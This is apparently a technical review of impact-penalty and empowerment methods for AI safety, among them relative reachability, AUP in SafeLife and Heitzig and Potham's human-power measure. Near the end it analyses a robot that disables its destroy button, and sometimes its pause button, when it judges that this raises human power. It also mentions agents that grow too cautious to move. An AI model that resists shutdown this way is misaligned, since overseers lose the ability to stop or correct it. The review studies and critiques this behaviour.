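The pole-balancing simulation by Klyubin and colleagues places an agent that maximises empowerment near a state it can't leave, and the agent keeps the pole up. But the agent has no other task, so the simulation doesn't show whether a penalty on lost empowerment would keep an agent out of a trap when entering it earns reward, or how much useful work the penalty would prevent.

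The gridworlds also had little or no randomness, and the 2019 reachability estimates assumed there was none. These experiments therefore don't show how trained agents would handle a floor that gives way one time in ten.

### Why the tables run out

Exact relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, while AUP with 30 auxiliary goals and five actions needs 150 values for each state. In a world with 1,000 states, relative reachability needs a million values and AUP needs 150,000. With a million states, relative reachability needs a trillion and AUP needs 150 million. Relative reachability needs fewer values than AUP only when there are fewer than 150 states.

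Puzzles with movable objects reach these sizes quickly. In a room with 20 free cells, adding a box multiplies the number of states by up to 20, and adding a coin doubles it. Adding both can multiply the number of pairs of states by 1,600, so it's not surprising that the exact future-task method ran out of memory at three boxes.

Sampling reduces the computation required. The future-task agents used 10 possible tasks at a time, and the learned version drew them from a store of 100 states the agent had visited. AUP therefore needs less computation mostly because it uses a small set of goals, and designers can also use a small set with reachability. With either method, a small sample can miss a loss that affects few goals.

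*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much larger test world and said that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) also noted that work on side effects had mostly used simple gridworlds that agents could solve with tables.

### AUP in SafeLife

SafeLife has billions of states, compared with dozens in the earlier gridworlds. It takes its rules from Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead and its next state depends on how many of its neighbours are alive. Small changes can spread unpredictably. SafeLife adds an agent that can move, create living cells and destroy them. No cell next to the agent comes to life or dies, so the agent can disrupt a changing pattern just by approaching it.

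Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, trained AUP agents on four SafeLife tasks. They first let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress what it saw into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. Earlier AUP experiments had used a separate random number for each state, but that would have taken far too long to learn in SafeLife. They then trained a second network for a million steps to learn the attainable utility for the auxiliary reward, and trained the agent on the task with the AUP penalty for 3.9 million steps.

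The task rewards did not depend on green cells. The researchers measured side effects by how much the positions of the green cells at the end of an episode differed from where they would have been without the agent. The table compares AUP, which adds a penalty to the standard learning algorithm PPO, with PPO alone.

| Task | Task reward | Side effects, as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher than PPO | 28% |
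| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower than PPO | 63% |
| Build patterns while new yellow cells appear at random | 111% of PPO's | 39% |

The researchers tuned the settings only on the first task, which also had the best result. When they compared settings on other sets of levels for that task, the default version of AUP had just over half as many side effects as PPO, so the 28% figure may be optimistic. The main comparison also tested agents on the levels they had trained on. In a further test, every episode took place in a new level, and even the worst AUP configuration had fewer side effects than PPO.

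A cruder penalty, which counted the cells that differed from the start of the episode, did better than AUP at protecting green cells in two of the static tasks. Agents trained with it earned less task reward, partly because it penalised moving a crate even when they could move it back. When yellow cells appeared at random, they wandered and usually earned nothing.

It is harder to explain why a single auxiliary goal was enough in SafeLife. In the small Options world, AUP needed about five goals, and more helped. In SafeLife, one worked well, while four and eight worked poorly. Turner and colleagues suggest that destroying a pattern lowers attainable utility for most goals at once, so the change in any one of them can reveal the damage. But the goal also has to be one that the agent can learn. When they replaced the compressed number with a random weighted sum of the image, AUP hardly reduced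 side effects on three of the four tasks.

They also suspect that the penalty helped guide the agents' learning, because AUP agents learned faster than PPO agents once the penalty began. Some of the improvement in task reward may therefore not come from preserving options.

Turner and colleagues prove that AUP penalises an action only lightly if the agent can easily reverse it. For rewards between 0 and 1, if the agent can move between two states in at most k certain steps either way, their attainable utilities differ by at most a fraction

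1 − γᵏ

of the maximum. The SafeLife agents used γ = 0.97. At that value, the limit is 26% for a change that takes 10 steps to reverse and 95% for one that takes 100. The guarantee therefore covers quick repairs and says almost nothing about slow ones. The SafeLife score doesn't test it directly either, because it counts disturbed green cells whether or not the agent could have restored them.

Training took moderately longer, at 8 hours on a graphics processor per run compared with 6 for PPO. The penalty's weight was a bigger problem. The agents trained with a maximum weight of 0.1. At 0.5 they became more cautious, and at higher values they stopped moving. The method also doesn't prevent an agent from making damaging mistakes during training.

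### Learning reversibility from the order of events

Another approach estimates irreversibility without first computing what the agent can reach. In *Learning the Arrow of Time*, Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to give each state a number, h, that tends to rise as time passes. The training data came only from an agent acting at random. The value of h stays level when the agent wanders between two rooms, because either room may come first, but it jumps when the agent breaks a vase, because the broken state always comes later. For four states that follow one another in a fixed order, one solution is −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so h rises by the same amount at each irreversible step.

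The test used a seven-by-seven grid in which each cell had a 50% chance of containing a vase. The network's output, h, rose by roughly the same amount for each vase broken, so the network had learned to count broken vases. The penalty for breaking a hundred vases should then be about a hundred times the penalty for breaking one, whereas under relative reachability it is only twice as large. In Sokoban, h rose sharply when the agent pushed a box against a wall.

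Rahaman and colleagues then trained an agent to cross the vase world with a fixed penalty for each large jump in h. It broke fewer vases than an agent without the penalty but reached its goal less often. They had not ensured that a path without vases existed, so some of these failures may have been unavoidable.

This method needs neither a list of states nor a model of what happens when the agent does nothing, but its estimates depend on the data. When Rahaman and colleagues added a clock to the state, h partly tracked the clock, although the jumps for broken vases mostly remained visible. They point out that training on the behaviour of an expert in *kintsugi*, the Japanese craft of repairing broken pottery, could teach the network that vases naturally become whole. They therefore used random behaviour, but this explores complicated worlds badly. Their penalty also compares each state with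 the one before, so an agent is penalised when somebody else eats the sushi, which gives it a reason to take the dish.

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, trained a network to put pairs of events from an agent's experience in chronological order. If two events always occur in the same order, an irreversible action probably separates them. Their method uses the network's estimate to guide exploration and to control which actions the agent may take. Because the estimate concerns only the order of two events, it could be the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. It may also wrongly indicate an irreversible action when the agent just has a habit of visiting one room before another.

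*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises that method for looking only a fixed time ahead, which can miss a long route back, and for applying one threshold to every action. It replaces the network with a running estimate of reversibility that the agent updates as it learns, over a horizon that designers can change without retraining. It also adds a rollback operation so that irreversible mistakes don't spoil later learning. Outside a simulator, a rollback can't restore a state that the agent has no way to reach.

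A robot that gets stuck while learning can instead ask a person for help. *When to Ask for Help* describes PAINT, an agent that learns to classify states as reversible or irreversible. It uses these classifications to decide when it needs an intervention. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) is a benchmark for agents that learn without resets, and it treats reversibility as a separate dimension.

### Adjusting the penalty while the agent runs

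The best penalty weight may change over time. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* tests this in a 10-by-12 gridworld with eight species of animals or plants, which multiply in summer and become sparse in winter. An agent crosses the grid to a goal, and its harm at each step is the number of organisms in the cell it enters. The auxiliary goals are to avoid harming each species, and the no-op is staying put.

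One agent used AUP with a fixed weight of 0.2. The other adjusted its weight after every step according to

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

where ℓₜ is 1 if the step did any harm and 0 otherwise, α is the share of harmful steps that the designers will accept, and η sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.225, each harmful step raises the weight by 0.775η and each harmless step lowers it by 0.225η. The table shows one run of 70 steps in each season.

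| Season and agent | Total harm | Longest wait, in steps | Cells visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer, fixed weight | 88 | 24 | 34 |
| Summer, adjusted weight | 61 | 14 | 24 |
| Winter, fixed weight | 19 | 33 | 19 |
| Winter, adjusted weight | 55 | 12 | 36 |

The fixed-weight agent did more harm in summer and wasted time in winter. In longer runs where both agents did harm on about 22.5% of steps, the adjusted agent earned more reward (70 versus 62), and its rate of harm varied much less between runs.

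The adjustment doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of harm. Over the two short runs, the adjusted agent did slightly more harm (116 compared with 107). The rule controls how often harm occurs, so a step that harms one organism counts the same as a step that harms ten.

The rule has a more basic weakness with irreversible actions, because it raises the weight only after harm has occurred. That works when new organisms keep appearing, but an agent in a trap cannot try again. The paper describes the method as less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes. The rule also needs someone to recognise harm, a requirement that AUP with random goals was meant to avoid.

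The paper's larger experiments use agents built on language models, and nobody has a practical way to compute such agents' attainable utility across a set of goals. Instead, other language models score each proposed action, and the penalty adds up the sizes of the differences between those scores and the scores for a cautious default. This formula has the same form as AUP but doesn't measure what the agent could still achieve. SafeLife is the largest world among these experiments in which an agent trained with a penalty on changes in its own attainable utility.

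## What changes when the options belong to a person?

Researchers normally compute relative reachability and AUP from the agent's own abilities. Suppose a robot and a person share the four-room house. The cellar door has no lock, and only the robot can operate an electronic lock on the study. The person is in the study when the robot locks the door. The robot can open it again at any time, so undiscounted relative reachability gives a penalty of zero, and the scaled AUP penalty tends to zero as γ approaches 1. But the person, who could reach four rooms, can now reach only one. Relative reachability computed from the person's abilities would give a penalty of 3/4, and the person's empowerment has fallen from 2 bits to 0.

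Shutdown reverses the pattern. It costs the robot every option it had, but people who can do the housework themselves may lose very little.

### When the agent's options stand in for ours

*Towards a New Impact Measure* uses the agent's own attainable utilities in place of humanity's. Turner writes that one could measure humanity's, but that this is complicated and that using the agent's own leads to better behaviour. The off-switch examples show why he might think so. Disabling the switch greatly changes the agent's attainable utility but might hardly change people's ability to achieve their goals at that moment, so a penalty based on people's ability could miss the warning sign.

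*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* justifies AUP with a case in which people correct the agent and then have it carry out the new goal. In that case, the agent's abilities are the right thing to measure. They also work as a proxy for a person's options when the agent and the person depend on the same things in the same way. If a robot burns the only fuel or breaks a vase that nobody can mend, the robot and the person lose the same options.

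The proxy fails when the robot can undo something that the person can't, as with the study door. Counting gains as well as losses doesn't help there, because the robot controlled the lock all along and has gained nothing. The proxy also fails if the person depends on something the robot never uses, such as a staircase in a house where the robot stays on one floor.

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) makes the same criticism of relative reachability and AUP. When the paper's agent finishes its task, it gets an extra reward equal to a "caring coefficient" times the value that others can expect from the state it leaves behind. In one example, an agent takes a tool from a shared shed and has to decide whether to put it back.

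Suppose the agent loses 4 points by returning the tool. The next worker is equally likely to be someone who earns 10 with the tool and 0 without it, or someone who earns 10 either way. Returning the tool raises the next worker's expected earnings from 5 to 10, so the agent returns it if the coefficient is above 0.8. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also describe a version that counts only the worst case. Returning the tool raises the worst case from 0 to 10, so a coefficient above 0.4 is enough.

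This method protects only the options the agent expects people to use. If the agent thinks nobody will want the tool, it can throw the tool away without losing any reward. The method's designers therefore need a good estimate of other people's goals, which AUP was meant to make unnecessary.

### Maximising a person's empowerment

Salge and Polani have the robot maximise the person's empowerment alongside its own, so it doesn't need to estimate the person's goals. In one simulation, a laser blocks the person's way but can't harm the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past. A penalty on changes in the robot's own options would give it no reason to go there. They also add a third quantity, the influence of the person's actions on what the robot senses, to keep the robot close enough to respond to the person.

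A robot that protects a person's options has to recognise people and model what they can sense and do. The horizon also causes difficulties, because a robot that looks only a few steps ahead might stop someone from falling into a pit, but it would also oppose an environmental law that restricts people now to prevent damage later.

Empowering one person can also take options from another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested this in gridworlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. The user and the bystander each walked to a goal, which then reappeared somewhere else. Yang and colleagues trained the assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and compared the bystander's empowerment with what it was under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Depending on the conditions, the trained assistant reduced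 the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated worlds, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm.

Yang and colleagues argue that relative reachability and AUP can miss such losses. A place may remain reachable, but only when the assistant decides to clear the way, so the bystander's own actions have less effect on whether anyone gets there.

The percentages show how often bystanders lost empowerment, not how much they lost. The measure also differs from empowerment as defined earlier, because it uses the information that a person's actions carry under their actual behaviour, not the maximum over all the ways they could behave. Someone who can choose freely between two doors but picks the left one 99% of the time scores 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for someone who picks each door half the time. A fall in the score could therefore mean that the bystander became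 more predictable without losing any options.

### Counting the goals a person can attain

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) object that empowerment has no clear connection to achieving goals. The interface with seven useless switches, described earlier, is an example. They propose a three-step measure of human power.

The first step gives each possible goal a score between 0 and 1. A goal is a set of states that a person might want the world to be in. If the person attains goal g after N steps, its score is

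C(s, g) = E[γ^N]

Like reachability, this measure is a discounted probability of success. It uses a model of how the person would actually pursue the goal, including their mistakes and what they expect others to do, rather than assuming the best possible policy. Heitzig and Potham call it a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility.

The second step raises each score to a power ζ greater than 1 and adds up the results. The third takes the logarithm:

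Power(s) = log₂ Σ over g of C(s, g)^ζ

A person who can attain any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power, the same as their empowerment. The two measures differ when outcomes are uncertain. Heitzig and Potham compare a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses, each with its own two outcomes. With ζ = 2, the squared probabilities of the certain outcomes add up to 1² + 1² = 2, which gives 1 bit of power. Those of the four uncertain outcomes add up to 4 × (1/2)² = 1, which gives 0 bits.

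| Measure | Two certain outcomes | Two coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Sum of the outcomes' reachabilities | 2 | 2 |
| Average attainable utility | 0.667 | 0.617 |
| Heitzig and Potham's power, ζ = 2 | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The choices have equal empowerment because the outcome always shows which coin the person tossed. Average attainable utility is slightly higher with certainty, because each coin's value is the average of a good reward and a possibly bad one.

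With ζ = 2, the measure ranks the recoverable world above the trap world (1 bit versus 0.58 bits), as squaring the reachabilities did.

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of requirements. Moving some chance of success from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one should increase power, so ζ must be greater than 1. Power from two independent situations should add up, which leads to the logarithm. They prefer ζ = 2 partly for its symmetry. A person with full control over k outcomes has log₂ k bits of power, and a person has −log₂ k bits if chance alone picks the outcome.

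They also prove an inequality relating power to empowerment. It applies to a perfectly rational person who makes one choice, with each possible outcome as a goal:

Power ≥ max over ways of choosing of [I(A; S′) − (ζ − 1) × H(S′ | A)]

Here I(A; S′) is the information that the outcome carries about the action, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty about the outcome once the action is known. At ζ = 1 the second term disappears, so power is at least as large as empowerment. At this setting, someone who ends up in the wrong one of two rooms 10% of the time has 0.85 bits of power and 0.53 bits of empowerment. At ζ = 2, power can be lower than ordinary empowerment, as it is for the coin tosses. The inequality can fail if the person makes mistakes, because only power accounts for them.

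Mistakes also mean that a longer menu can reduce a person's power. Under a standard model of imperfect choice, in which people choose better options more often but not always, the best number of options is about

(e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

where β measures how reliably the person picks what they want. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, that is about six. A robot that maximised empowerment would offer as many options as it could.

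For a group, Heitzig and Potham combine people's power so that those with the least count most:

Group power = −log₂ Σ over people of 2^(−ξ × power)

The parameter ξ sets the aversion to inequality. At ξ = 1, if two people have 1 bit each and one of them loses it, no gain for the other can make up for the loss. If there are two other people, the loss is outweighed when each of them rises from 1 bit to more than 2. The bystander in Yang and colleagues' worlds would therefore have some protection, but not an absolute right to their last option.

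Heitzig and Potham intend this measure for a robot to maximise, but not too aggressively, because the measure may be wrong. They also describe using it as a constraint on a robot with another task. The robot could take an action only if expected long-term human power would be at least as good as if today's level continued forever. They warn that such constraints may be impossible to satisfy. For example, if people are about to lose power whatever the robot does, the robot would have no permissible action.

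### Asking before an irreversible act

Heitzig and Potham's robot sometimes asks for confirmation before it obeys. In their example, a person wants the robot to do either A or B, and the robot's action ends the episode. The person gives the wrong answer with probability ε each time. The robot acts once it has heard the same answer k times in a row, counting the original order. If the answers in a round disagree, it starts again. Each answer takes one step, so the discounted probability that the person gets what they want is

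C = γᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ / (1 − γᵏ(1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ))

The numerator covers a round in which every answer is right. The denominator accounts for rounds with mixed answers, which only cause delay. The table shows C at γ = 0.99.

| Chance of a wrong answer | Acts on the first order | Needs to hear it twice | Needs to hear it three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.985 | 0.980 | 0.970 |
| 10% | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.958 |
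| 30% | 0.693 | 0.816 | 0.856 |
| 50% | 0.495 | 0.480 | 0.445 |

At an error rate of 10%, the robot does best by asking for confirmation once, so that it hears the order twice. Asking wastes time when errors are very rare and gives the robot no information when the answers are random. The robot always obeys in the end, because the person can't attain either goal until it acts.

According to Heitzig and Potham, a robot that maximises empowerment would have no reason to ask, because empowerment does not account for human mistakes. If it discounted for delay, it would obey immediately.

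An irreversible act gives the robot a second reason to ask, because the act would end the person's power to change their mind and waiting preserves that power for longer. The figures above don't include this benefit, because the example assumes a robot that optimizes only for the person's present power. The figures also don't depend on how much the action would destroy. With the same error rate and discount factor, the robot would ask only once before demolishing a house, the same as before painting a fence. A fuller model could include the options that each action leaves open.

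### A pause button but no destroy button

Heitzig and Potham also consider a robot that can enable or disable two buttons, one to pause it and one to destroy it. The person has y bits of power with the robot's help and x bits without it. Each enabled button adds 1 bit, because it gives the person another choice about the robot. The robot expects the person to pause it on a fraction p of steps and to destroy it with probability q at each step. They conclude that, for most values, the robot permits pausing but disables the destroy button.

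With one person and the simplest parameter values, the robot's objective subtracts 2^(−power) at each step. If the destroy button is off, enabling the pause button is worthwhile when

γp < 1/(2^(y − x) − 1)

The robot permits any amount of pausing if its help is worth 1 bit, but only up to about one step in seven if its help is worth 3 bits. Heitzig and Potham report a limit of about 1 in 11 for x = 90 and y = 100, a ten-bit difference. However, their proof raises the number of bits to a negative power, whereas their objective raises 2 to minus the number of bits. Under the objective as defined, the limit is about 1 in 1,000. So when people depend heavily on the robot, its willingness to be paused is less secure than their figure suggests.

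Destruction is worse for the person by this measure because it is permanent. If pausing is rare, the robot leaves the destroy button enabled only when

q < (1 − γ)/(γ × (2^(y − x + 2) − 2))

At γ = 0.99, if the robot's help is worth 1 bit, the robot tolerates at most about a 1 in 600 risk of being destroyed per step. Even if its help is worth nothing, the limit is about 1 in 200, because destroying the robot also removes the person's choices about whether to pause or destroy it. The limit falls towards zero as γ approaches 1, because a higher γ gives more weight to the future.

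The robot disables the destroy button unless it assigns a low probability to people pressing it, which weakens human control. People are most likely to press it if they believe something is wrong with the robot, perhaps including its estimate of their power. The pause button isn't a complete substitute, because the robot disables that too if its help is worth more than about 1 bit and it expects people to keep it paused permanently.

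Heitzig and Potham are not sure that this behaviour is undesirable. They note that the robot refuses to be destroyed, or even paused, only when refusing increases human power by their measure. That defence holds only if the measure and the robot's model of the world are right. They acknowledge that a robot might learn a convenient but inaccurate model, and they call for independent red-teaming, in which outsiders look for ways the system could fail. Their results are calculations for small examples, and they leave experiments to later work.

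Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, start instead from the requirement that people can stop the agent. They define shutdown instructability, a form of obedience to instructions about shutting down, and prove that it implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user. A robot that disables its destroy button because people might use it weakens this kind of control, even if it estimates their power accurately.

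Heitzig and Potham suggest that designers could reduce the conflict by making the robot assume that it may break down at any step. This assumption would discourage the robot from making people dependent on its help. The difference between y and x would then be smaller, and the robot would have less reason to resist being paused or destroyed.
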